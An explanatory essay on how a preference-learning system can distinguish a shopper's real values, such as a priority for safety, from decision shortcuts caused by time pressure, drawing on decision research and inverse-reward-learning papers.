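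But the learner can't get the power itself from the shopper's choices. In AutoCog's experiments, a power of 1 has a clear meaning because the validities are on the screen, but the shopper's weights aren't written down anywhere. Starting weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a power of 1 when unhurried and 4 when hurried, predict the same choices as starting weights of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 with powers of 1/4 and 1. Under the first description, hurry exaggerates the shopper's concern for safety. Under the second, hurry reveals the shopper's real concern and having time dilutes it. The learner needs some other reason to prefer the first, such as what the shopper says on looking back at both purchases.

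The rule account makes a similar assumption implicitly, because the learner treats choices made by weighing trade-offs as the ones that express values. That would be a mistake for someone who has a lexical priority for safety but sometimes counts advantages when hurried, since the choices that follow the safety priority would be the ones that express their values.

The accounts also lead to different predictions about new products. Suppose the maker of B raises its comfort rating from 8 to 10. If hurried shoppers use the lexicographic rule on 80% of choices, as in the earlier example, 74% will still take A. If they weigh everything with a power of 4, most will now take B. A learner who can show hurried shoppers both versions of B can find out which account describes them better.

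## Tests of whether a priority is a value

Knowing which rule hurried shoppers use isn't enough for a learner to tell whether safety comes first in their values. If it does, the priority should persist when conditions change, including how shoppers are asked about it. No improvement in comfort or price, however large, should make up for a loss of safety. Shoppers should also endorse the priority on reflection, once they have seen what they give up for it. Researchers can test for all three, but each test can mislead.

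### Changing the question

People's priorities can change even when nobody is in a hurry and there are only two options. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). One problem concerned road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. One safety programme would reduce them to 500 and cost $55 million a year, while another would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% took the programme that saved more lives.

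In a matching task, other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4% gave answers implying that they preferred the programme that saved more lives. That programme saves 70 more people for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Two thirds of the people who chose between the programmes seemed to value a life at more than that, compared with almost none of those who did the matching task.

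This is the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match. The usual explanation is that people can choose by asking which option is better on what matters most, but to match they have to work out how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of another.

For example, a researcher could ask the shopper how comfortable product A would need to be to match product B. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the answer is a comfort rating of about 9.7. A's actual rating is 3, so the answer implies that the shopper prefers B, even if they took A in the shop because it was safer. A shopper with a lexical priority for safety could not give a number, because they would prefer A even if its comfort rating were 0.

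*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the result to other ways of asking about preferences. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched or stated an amount of money. Ratings fell in between. Lee and Hare (2021) found a related pattern in six data sets in which people both evaluated snack foods and chose between them. Models that let an attribute's importance differ between the two tasks explained the choices, response times and confidence ratings better than models that kept it the same.

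A priority that appears in choices and disappears in matching is poor evidence of a lexical priority. But the disagreement between choice and matching doesn't show which is closer to the person's values. In a report on elicitation effects, Tversky describes the hypothesis that an attribute gets more weight when it is compatible with the response. If so, people who answer in dollars may give too much weight to dollars, and matching could understate how much they care about lives.

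Stable answers are not conclusive either. Across 22 studies, *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* compared choices with the amounts people would pay or accept, and found that context affected the amounts less. The authors expected this only where a product's attributes are related to its market price. Someone who says what they would pay for a safer car seat may be recalling what such seats cost. Their answer would then be stable because shop prices are stable, and would show little about how they value safety.

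A learner can make the test stricter by changing several things at once, such as the time available, the number of options and the form of the question. A priority that persists through all of these changes is unlikely to be a side effect of any one of them. But it could still be a habit. Participants in Bröder and Schiffer's stock market game mostly kept their old rule after the payoffs changed.

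### Offering very large compensation

If a shopper who puts safety first deliberately accepts less of it, even once, for enough comfort or a low enough price, the priority is not absolute. Refusals cannot prove that the priority is absolute, because a shopper who turns down every offer might accept a better one.

Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that people say they would never trade off. *Protected Values* (1997) describes them as absolute values that people resist trading for other things, especially money, and notes that they cause difficulty for government agencies that rely on cost-benefit analysis. It proposes that these values express rules about actions rather than consequences.

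On that theory, refusing to sell something is different from wanting as much of it as possible. A parent may refuse any sum of money to accept a less safe car seat, because taking the money would feel like a betrayal, but still not spend all their savings on the safest one. Lexical priority for safety would require the parent to do both. A learner who has seen only the refusal doesn't know what the parent would give up to get more safety. The same parent may also drive the child to a swimming pool for fun, which trades a little safety for enjoyment rather than money.

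Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold such values in a study published in 2000. According to the thesis *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, they asked people whether trade-offs would be acceptable in various scenarios. When someone said that a thing should never be allowed, they asked that person to imagine cases in which it would be acceptable, and people then made fewer absolute claims. Baron and Leshner called protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". The thesis suggests that some people state a rule as absolute because they haven't thought of the cases in which breaking it would be right.

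A person who says "never" may mean only "not for anything I can think of at the moment", so a learner should not treat the word as a report of lexical priority without asking about extreme cases. But people may also have dropped their claims because they could tell from the question that the researcher expected a counterexample, in which case the study partly measured how easily people give way to one.

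The result of a test also depends on what is offered in exchange. Someone who says that nobody should ever cut down an ancient forest may make an exception if the trees contain a cure for a fatal disease. This shows that the forest doesn't come before human lives, but the person may still refuse to cut it down for timber or jobs. Similarly, a shopper who would accept a less safe car to get an injured stranger to hospital may still put safety above comfort. To find out whether safety has priority over comfort, the learner has to offer the shopper more comfort in exchange for less safety.

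Small exceptions are harder to interpret. Suppose the shopper gives up a tenth of a point of safety for one point of comfort. A strict lexical priority rules this out, but the shopper may be treating a tenth of a point as no difference, as the employer in Tversky's example did with small gaps in IQ scores. A person can sincerely refuse to trade safety away and still not care about differences they consider meaningless. Similarly, someone who accepts a one in a billion risk of death for a pleasant outing may be rounding the risk down to zero.

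The learner can distinguish these cases by repeating the small trade. It starts with a product rated 7 on safety and 0 on comfort, and offers one more point of comfort for a tenth of a point less safety, ten times in a row. The last product scores 6 on safety and 10 on comfort. The learner then offers a direct choice between the first product and the last.

| Shopper | Each small trade | Direct choice between first and last |
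|---|---|---|
| Strict lexical priority for safety | Refuses | Takes the first |
| Priority for safety, ignores gaps up to half a point | Accepts | Takes the first |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Accepts | Takes the last |

The shopper in the second row accepts a series of small trades and ends up with a product they would have rejected at the start. A purchasing service that learned only from those trades would conclude that the shopper was happy to exchange safety for comfort, and would keep making that exchange for them. The small trades show that safety doesn't always take strict priority, but they leave open whether the shopper would accept a large loss of safety.

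Survey researchers usually can't offer real compensation for extreme trades, so most answers about them are hypothetical. People lose nothing by refusing an imaginary million dollars, and refusing may make them feel principled. The test is most convincing when the offer is real and the person accepts it.

### Asking people to reflect

Someone who sees what they gave up by following a priority may decide that it was a mistake, or may stand by it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, developed a way to test this with real money, although they applied it to six general principles of rational choice and not to priorities. One was transitivity, which some participants in Tversky's 1969 experiment violated by making circular choices. Another was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who picks an option from a set of three to pick it again when one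 of the other two is removed.

For each principle, 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose themselves. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. Whenever their choices broke a principle they had adopted, they saw the conflict on the screen and could change the choices, drop the principle or leave everything as it was.

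About 85% of participants adopted each principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each principle, to check that people were not just agreeing with whatever appeared on the screen. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer C to A. About 10% adopted these opposites.

The table shows how people resolved the conflicts. The rows don't add up to 100% because a few people changed their choices without removing the conflict, or changed both their choices and the principle.

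| Principle | Changed the choices to fit it | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (adding the same extra lottery to both options should not change the preference) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The six opposites | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a change of choices as an admission that the original choices were mistakes. If they are right, people make many choices that they would reject on reflection, and a learner who treats every choice as an expression of values will misjudge them. People who had adopted a principle broke it about as often as people who hadn't (30% versus 24% of the time). So a shopper who sincerely says that safety comes first may not shop that way.

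Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, later reanalysed the data, giving each person equal weight however many violations they had made, and found a less general result. People corrected violations of a principle reliably more often than violations of its opposite for only two of the six principles, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who adopted the principle and then violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for those who had adopted its opposite. The difference is statistically clear, but most violations were left uncorrected. The opposite principle makes little sense, yet 51% of participants adopted it, so many of them probably had not understood what they were agreeing to.

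In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues changed the design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They left out the nonsensical opposites, which might have made the real principles look better by comparison. They used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the principles, such as avoiding the regret of seeing that the other lottery would have paid more. And they let people revise all their choices related to a principle, including those that didn't conflict with it.

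About 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choices and did not endorse the principle in the end. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity, whereas most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had corrected their transitivity violations. The results most likely differ because the two experiments gave people different things to reflect on. People who see only a rule and a choice that conflicts with it tend to change the choice, but those who also see a reason they might have had for the choice often keep it.

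The same method could test a priority directly. Before seeing any products, the shopper decides whether to commit to buying by the rule "always take the safest". Later they see that this meant buying A, and what they missed by not having B. If they drop the rule, the priority was probably a shortcut, and if they keep it, they have endorsed it knowing what they gave up.

But effort can also affect this test. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that if deciding takes effort, a person may adopt a rule that they consider mostly right, so a shopper might take the safest product without giving safety absolute priority. People also tired of revising. In a version of the experiment where they had to pay a dollar to make a choice themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A shopper may therefore leave the safety rule in place because they are tired, not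 because they endorse it.

Another problem is that the researcher decides what the shopper sees. Showing B's comfort rating invites regret about the lost comfort, while showing photographs of accidents would invite relief. A learner who wants to know whether the person endorses the priority should show both and ask again on another day.

### Keeping the difficulty and removing the value

Another test keeps the problem equally complicated but removes what the person is supposed to care about. If the pattern remains, the value can't be producing it in that version. Oprea (2024) applied this test to attitudes to risk in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. People tend to value a small chance of winning at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less. Economists often treat these and similar patterns as preferences about risk.

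Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes with money in them. In one lottery, 10 boxes held $25 and the rest were empty, and the computer opened one box at random to determine the payment. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, the person received the average of all 100 boxes, which was $2.50. Valuing this mirror at any other amount is an error, because its payment is certain.

People made nearly the same errors with lotteries and with their riskless mirrors. The tendency to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, which reverses for losses, was about 97% as strong with mirrors, and extra sensitivity to losses was about 80% as strong. Of the 184 people in the main experiment, 82% showed the patterns with mirrors, and those who showed them strongly with mirrors also tended to do so with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). If the patterns came purely from feelings about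 risk, people should show them with lotteries alone, but just 14% did.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu object in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* that the experiment was confusing. They found that the similarity between answers about lotteries and riskless mirrors came from the 75% of participants who made an error on the comprehension questions. These participants also chose clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. If they mistook the mirrors for lotteries, they would have answered the same way about both even if they had real preferences about risk.

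In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea argues that the similarity disappears only if the analyst both excludes everyone who made an error and looks at the median. The average valuations of mirrors among the remaining participants still show the patterns, and he considers the median a poor summary of these data. Both sides could be partly right if most of these participants valued the mirrors correctly while a minority made large valuation errors in the usual direction.

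A post on Data Colada, a blog on research methods, also points out that Oprea's paper doesn't explain how complexity would produce these particular patterns, a problem that remains whichever average is used. Finding the same pattern without risk shows only that risk is not necessary for it. People could still have preferences about risk that push their choices in the same direction.

To adapt the design to priorities, an experimenter could show the shopper the ratings of A and B and pay them the weighted total, in dollars, of the one they choose, using the shopper's own weights. A would pay $4.80 and B $6.80, and nobody would use either product. If the shopper still chooses A, they are taking a shortcut or haven't understood the payment, because their own safety is no longer at stake. If they choose B for the money but A for themselves under the same conditions, the ratings weren't too hard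 to combine, and a concern for safety beyond the stated weights becomes a more plausible explanation for choosing A.

Someone could also take A both times for different reasons, using a shortcut when the money was at stake and acting on conviction when buying for their own family. The test is therefore better evidence that a priority can arise without the value than that the value is absent. The dispute over comprehension also matters here, because a shopper who thinks the task is to pick the best product will treat the paid version as ordinary shopping.

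Another of Oprea's results bears on all tests of persistence, because it shows that the form of a question can matter more than what is at stake. Changing how people stated their valuations moved those valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

### Whether there is a stable value to find

All these tests are meant to detect a value that the person already has. According to the theory of constructed preferences, people often have no such value in mind and form an answer when someone asks. Slovic argued for this view in 1995, and Payne, Bettman and Johnson's work on switching between rules belongs to the same tradition. Tversky's report on elicitation effects points out that if people had a well-defined order of preferences, as standard theory assumes, equivalent ways of asking would reveal the same order, but they reveal different ones.

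On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the 67% or the 4% in the road safety problem shows how people really value lives. They had probably never thought about what a life is worth in dollars, and the two questions led them to an answer in different ways. A learner trying to infer their true safety weight would be looking for something that didn't exist before they were asked.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade argued in a 1999 article that if people construct their preferences, researchers should judge an answer by how the person arrived at it, much as inspectors judge a building by whether the builders followed the building code. An answer is better if the person considered all the relevant attributes, understood them and had time to compare them. By this standard, a hurried choice of A reflects a badly constructed preference, even if the person had no better one at the time.

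The theory that people construct preferences when they choose allows for some stable values. Someone who has bought the same coffee for twenty years doesn't invent a preference in the shop, and a parent who has lost a child in a car accident may have a definite view about car seats. People seem most likely to construct preferences when the choice is unfamiliar, the attributes conflict and the units are hard to compare, as with lives and dollars. The tests should therefore give more consistent results for familiar choices.

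Some welfare economists try to draw conclusions without deciding what the person's true preference is. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) separate the options from the conditions of the choice, such as a deadline or the order of a list, that should not affect how good the options are for the person. They then count option A as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any condition the analyst accepts as relevant.

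Leaving occasional slips aside, the shopper takes E over F whether hurried or not, so the approach ranks E above F. But they take A when they use the shortcut and B when they weigh everything, so the approach doesn't rank A and B. This is cautious, though it gives a purchasing service no guidance on the choices where it needs some.

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If a record of the shopper's search showed that they never looked at B's comfort rating, the analyst might drop the hurried choice, and the remaining choices would favour B. But a person with a lexical priority for safety would not look at the comfort rating either, because it could not change their decision. Skipping the rating is therefore evidence of a mistake only if the shopper does not have that priority, so an analyst who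 discards the choice has already assumed something about the shopper's values.

Goldin and Reck (2020) use the people whose choices don't depend on the conditions. Suppose that 70% of hurried shoppers take A, compared with 20% of similar shoppers who have time. If hurrying only ever moves people from B to A, then 20% would take A in either case, 30% would take B in either case, and 50% would change. Among the consistent shoppers, the share who prefer A is

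20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%

The learner needs only two comparable groups, one in each condition, and doesn't have to see the same person in both. But the 40% applies only to the half who choose consistently. For the half who change, the learner can't tell from their choices which condition reflects their preference, so the share of all shoppers who prefer A could be anywhere between 20% and 70%. Narrowing that range requires another assumption, such as that people who change have the same preferences as consistent people of similar age and income.

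The calculation also fails if hurrying moves some people the other way, as it would if shoppers with a real priority for safety counted advantages when rushed. Suppose 15% of shoppers switch from A to B for this reason. The shares in the two groups could still be 70% and 20%, but with only 5% always choosing A, 15% always choosing B and 65% switching from B to A. The true share choosing A among consistent shoppers is then 25%, while the formula still gives 40%.

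### Whether unhurried choices are the true ones

There are good reasons to treat a person's unhurried choice as the one that reflects their values, though these reasons may not settle the question. With time, people can look at every attribute and correct slips. Olschewski and Rieskamp found that people under time pressure chose clearly worse gambles more often, and few would call those choices an expression of their values.

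This argument shows that hurried choices contain more errors, but not that every difference between hurried and unhurried choices is an error. Someone can make a commitment so that they don't have to decide again each time. Suppose a parent reads about accidents and resolves never to compromise on the safety of a car seat. If they are rushed when they visit the shop, they buy the safest seat. If they have a quiet afternoon, they notice that another seat is much more comfortable and half the price, hear from a salesperson that the difference in safety is tiny, and buy that one. The next day they regret it. The hurried choice fits their considered values better, because they had already thought about the trade-off when they made the resolution.

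The effect of extra time also depends on whether people use it to notice attributes they had missed or to find excuses for what they were tempted to do. An accuracy score based on the weighted total can't distinguish these uses, and would rate the parent's regretted purchase as the better decision.

Still, the objection doesn't justify treating hurried choices as evidence of true preferences. A priority that appears under pressure may come from a commitment, but it may also come from a shortcut or habit, which is probably much more common in everyday shopping. A parent with a commitment should be able to state it before seeing any products, apply it when there are only two seats and plenty of time to resist temptation, and regret breaking it. Someone who only took a shortcut would be glad to learn that the other seat was nearly as safe and far more comfortable.

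The most useful evidence is therefore what the person says when they are neither rushed nor looking at a tempting option, together with how they feel about both purchases afterwards. This evidence can still mislead. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke the principles they had adopted as often as others did, and people may state commitments because they like to think of themselves as careful parents. If the parent's statement, regret and choices under pressure all agree, the choice made on the quiet afternoon is more likely to be the exception. If the statement is the only sign of the priority, and the parent happily buys the comfortable seat whenever there is time, the learner has little reason to believe the statement.

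## How a preference learner can separate values from conditions

The parent's statements about car seats are behaviour, just like the purchases. To interpret either, a learner needs some view of how the parent gets from values to actions, which it can't learn from the actions alone.

### Two accounts of the same shopper

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner, the procedure that turns those wants into actions. Choice rules, habits and mistakes belong to the planner. The learner observes only the actions and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from them.

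Suppose the shopper always takes A when in a hurry and B when there is time to spare. Leaving mistakes aside, at least two explanations fit this pattern.

| | What the shopper wants | How the shopper chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut account | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at all times | Weighs everything when there is time, looks only at safety in a hurry |
| Changing-values account | The same weights when there is time, but a safety weight of 0.95 in a hurry | Always weighs everything |

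If the ratings are whole numbers, the two accounts predict the same choice for every pair of products that differ in safety, so a learner can't tell which account is right by observing more of these choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values. The shopper could even hate safety and be very bad at avoiding it. The theorem holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more choices doesn't help. A learner who acts on a guess about the values, without assuming anything about the planner, can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible guess.

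Choosing the simplest account may not lead the learner to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, and find that some very strange accounts are among the simplest. In one, the shopper wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, the shopper wants exactly whatever they end up doing. Programs for these accounts are short because they can run a program for a sensible account to get the shopper's behaviour, then add a line such as "the shopper wants whatever this program outputs".

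Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even show whether the shopper likes or dislikes safety, because reversing both the values and the planner gives the same choices and takes hardly any extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account must be longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify which of the person's habits are biases.

People still often agree when they judge each other's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a roughly sensible way to pursue it. One of their examples is close to the queue. Suppose an agent can change how a person behaves through manipulative advertising or a drug. If the person acts differently with the drug, it must affect their values, their planner or both. The behaviour doesn't rule out that the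 drug changed what the person wants. Most people would reject that explanation, but they would be relying on a judgement about drugs.

### An assumption about the queue

For the shopper, the useful assumption is that the queue changes the rule and leaves the values alone. The learner can then fit the values, the rules and the conditions together:

P(choice | condition) = Σ π(rule | condition) × P(choice | rule, values)

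The sum runs over the rules, as in the mixture models described earlier. The probability of each rule depends on the condition, but the values are the same in every condition. Bayes' rule then gives

P(values, π | all choices) ∝ P(values) × P(π) × the product of P(choice | condition) over all the choices

where ∝ means "proportional to". "Values" can stand for a set of weights or for a lexical priority.

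The model can recover the shopper's real weights from the same choices that gave wrong weights under the plain logit model. Suppose the learner knows how noisy the choices are and again has to find only the safety weight. The shopper takes E over F 90% of the time in both conditions. Choices made on safety alone give E 90% of the time, so weighed choices must too, which requires a safety weight of 0.5. The logit model had estimated 1.55 from unhurried choices and 3.45 from hurried ones. With a weight of 0.5, the shopper picks A over B in 10% of weighed choices. The observed shares of 26% and 74% then imply that the shopper used the lexicographic rule on 20% of unhurried choices and 80% of hurried ones.

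The learner can also predict choices in a shop with no queue, even if most of its data comes from crowded shops. Without the assumption, the learner could explain the choices between A and B just as well with "gave safety a weight of 0.95 at 80% of hurried moments" as with "looked only at safety on 80% of hurried choices". The adjustable-weight account needs an equivalent assumption, that hurry changes the power and not the starting weights.

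The assumption isn't quite enough, because the shopper might always have a lexical priority but drift away from it when there is time to browse, like the parent who talked themselves into the comfortable car seat. To rule this out, the learner must also assume that people's choices reflect their values better when they have more time, which is usually but not always true.

A deadline can also change how much something is worth to a person. Ten minutes really are worth more than usual to a commuter who is late for a job interview, and a transport agency would be wrong to attribute the choice of a fast, expensive trip to a decision shortcut. The same event can also cause both hurry and concern, so parents whose baby arrives tomorrow may be rushed and also have good reason to be thinking about safety.

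Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by limiting the time people have to choose a product without changing how they will use it. If the product arrives next week either way, a fifteen-second limit on choosing gives people no reason to want a safer one. With purchase records, researchers can rarely be sure that time pressure didn't also change how buyers would use the product.

### What a few unhurried choices are worth

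A learner might have two hypotheses about a new shopper. Under fixed priority, the shopper always puts safety first and takes A 90% of the time in every condition, choosing otherwise only by mistake. Under switching, the shopper is willing to trade safety against other features, and takes A 74% of the time when in a hurry and 26% of the time otherwise.

Suppose the learner sees ten hurried choices, eight of them for A. The choices are more probable under switching than under fixed priority by a factor of

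(0.74 ÷ 0.9)⁸ × (0.26 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1.4

This is almost no evidence. If the hypotheses started out equally likely, switching now has a probability of 59%. Then the learner sees ten unhurried choices, three of them for A. The factor is

(0.26 ÷ 0.9)³ × (0.74 ÷ 0.1)⁷ ≈ 29,000

Even a learner who had started out 99% sure of the fixed priority should now be more than 99% sure of switching.

Ratios like 29,000 to 1 depend heavily on which hypotheses are compared. The table shows how strongly the same choices favour switching over other versions of the priority.

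| Alternative to switching | Eight of ten hurried choices for A | Three of ten unhurried choices for A |
|---|---|---|
| Priority, 10% mistakes | 1.4 to 1 | 29,000 to 1 |
| Priority, 26% mistakes | 1 to 1 | 66 to 1 |
| Priority, pure guessing | 6 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Priority when hurried, usually counts advantages when unhurried | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In hurried choices, a real priority with a 26% mistake rate looks the same as switching. A learner that wrongly fixed the mistake rate at 10% would favour switching by about 30,000 to 1 after a hundred hurried choices with 74 for A, even though those choices are no evidence of switching.

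The learner can check the mistake rate using choices between E and F. If an unhurried shopper takes E nine times out of ten, that result is about 40 times more probable if the shopper makes mistakes 10% of the time than if they guess, so guessing is no longer a good explanation.

E and F don't help with the last row. A shopper who has a real priority but usually counts advantages when unhurried could choose A exactly as often as the switching shopper in both conditions. Suppose the learner gives this possibility a 10% chance at the start and splits the rest evenly between fixed priority and switching. After all twenty choices, fixed priority is practically ruled out, switching has a probability of about 82%, and the priority with counting has about 18%. More choices between A and B would not change that 18%. The learner has to ask the shopper or use a pair such as G and H, for which weighing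 and counting advantages lead to different choices.

The calculation also treats the ten choices as independent. If a shopper instead settles on one rule for the whole visit, ten choices from one unhurried visit favour switching over fixed priority by about 5,200 to 1, and the ten hurried choices slightly favour fixed priority. The unhurried evidence is still strong, but several short visits would provide more evidence than one long one.

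### Learners that model limited decision makers

Several research groups have built learners that estimate a person's values together with the limits on their decision making. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who give in to temptation or don't know all the facts. A simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The person divides the value of a meal d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience.

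With k at 1, suppose a vegetarian cafe is worth 10 to a person and a doughnut shop on the way is worth 6. Three steps from the doughnuts and five from the cafe, the cafe scores 1.7 and the doughnuts score 1.5, so the person sets off for the cafe. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts score 6 and the cafe, two steps further on, scores 3.3, so the person goes in. Being near the doughnuts, like standing in a queue, changes the choice without changing either value.

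Evans and colleagues' learner estimates a person's values, beliefs, impatience and noise together. In one test, the data showed a person eating doughnuts twice and going to the cafe once, by a longer route that avoided the doughnuts. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A learner without a model of temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and attributed the cafe trip to noise.

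Fifty human judges saw the same three trips, and 54% of them also thought that the person preferred the cafe, which is hardly different from an even split given the margin of 7 percentage points. The learner also relies on a normative assumption that the values before discounting are the real ones. Agreement with human judges shows at best that people share this assumption. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human opinion for evaluating these learners.

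Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking as the unknown:

P(action) = Σ P(budget | person) × P(action | values, budget)

This model replaces the rule in the joint model above with a thinking budget. It suits procedures that give an answer whenever the person stops. A shopper who checks safety, then comfort, then price would choose A after checking one attribute and B after two or three, so the same procedure produces both choices under different budgets.

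Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze whose exits had different rewards. Their learner recovered these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a learner that treated all bad moves as noise. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of the rewards. So even when the agents fitted the model exactly, it was easier to learn how far they looked ahead than what they wanted.

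They also studied human chess games, where players with more time on the clock had larger estimated budgets, as expected. They first learned how good each position is from about six million moves, then kept those values fixed while estimating the budgets. That is reasonable in chess because every player wants to win, but shoppers have no such shared goal. Even in chess the gain in accuracy was small. Their model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best rival model.

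Experience can also change how people choose without changing what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that watches someone who is still finding out how to get what they want. The paper proves guarantees for the learner's estimates under some assumptions about how the person improves, and proves that no guarantee is possible under others.

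### Where response times can mislead

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) begins with another limit on what choices reveal. Even if someone chooses one option more often than another, an analyst can't conclude that they prefer it without assuming something about the noise. In the paper's example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one in twenty chance of 20. Their taste for risk varies, and they take the gamble only 40% of the time. But their preference is much stronger when they favor the gamble than when they favor the sure payment, so the gamble's average utility is slightly higher.

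Their solution uses the fact that people usually decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. An analyst can infer a preference for x over y, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise, if

p(x) × F(x, t) ≥ p(y) × F(y, t) for every time t

where p(x) is the probability of choosing x and F(x, t) is the share of those choices made within time t. In other words, whenever the analyst stops the clock, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this condition recovers the right preferences from data generated by many standard models, including the logit model.

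The condition gives the wrong answer for a shopper who switches rules. The hurried shopper makes 80% of choices on safety alone, and these choices are quick and mostly lead to A. At any time cutoff, A has therefore been chosen more often than B, and the condition implies a preference for A, although B's total is two points higher. The analyst has mistaken the speed of a short rule for a strong preference. The analyst also couldn't detect the mistake from a poor fit, because with only two options, some model of the kind they study fits any pattern of choices and decision times.

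The unhurried choices are less likely to mislead a learner. The quick ones lean towards A and the slow ones towards B, so the condition may not imply a preference for either product. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that impulsive tendencies and alternative decision processes complicate the link between speed and utility. A learner should therefore first use response times to help identify which rule produced a choice, and treat speed as a sign of strong preference only among choices made by weighing trade-offs.

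### What a wrong model of the person costs

A learner's model of how people choose will always be somewhat wrong. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating people as noisy but rational choosers distorts the inferred values far more than the irrationality itself does. In its example, a person in a grid sees only the rewards a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby one. A learner that assumes the person saw everything concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. A learner can make the same mistake about the shopper who never looked at B's comfort rating.

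Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a slightly wrong model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, lead a learner to infer badly wrong values. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, there is, for any learner's model and any data, a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose values the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is contrived, since they deviate from the model only at exactly the actions in the learner's data.

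Their more encouraging result applies when choice probabilities respond smoothly and strongly enough to a person's values, a condition called strong log-concavity. The average squared error in the values is then at most

(2 ÷ c) × D

where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the values. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the model's. So if the learner halves D, the limit on the error halves too.

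Hong and colleagues found that better models of a person gave better estimates of the reward. This held for simulated people who overestimated their control over events, undervalued the future or were still learning, and for ten real people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft.

The shopper example follows a similar pattern. If the learner assumes that the shopper always weighs everything, D is about 0.10 for unhurried choices between A and B and 1.16 for hurried ones, and the squared errors in the safety weight are about 1.1 and 8.7. The estimate gets worse gradually as the model gets worse. But even the smaller error triples the safety weight, so a small D is not always harmless.

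The guarantee doesn't cover this shopper. As long as safety remains the most important attribute, someone using the lexicographic rule chooses the same product whether safety's weight is 0.5 or 0.9. The choice probabilities then don't change with the weight, which violates the guarantee's condition. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of values best explains the data once the learner has the right model of the person, and so set aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They warn that someone who relies on the guarantee when its conditions don't hold could infer catastrophically wrong values without knowing it.

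### A procedure for the learner

A purchasing service can separate values from conditions much more easily if it can ask its customers questions than if it has only their receipts. It should first decide at random which questions have a time limit, because customers who are already in a hurry may differ in other ways. It should ask more questions without a limit than with one. In the example, an unhurried choice between A and B provides on average about eleven times as much evidence as a hurried one.

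Most of the questions should be conflict trials, with some pairs like E and F to measure mistakes. If the service suspects that customers count advantages, it also needs pairs like G and H. Which pairs are conflict trials depends on the customer's weights, so the service can estimate rough weights from a short first round of questions and use them to choose the pairs for the next round.

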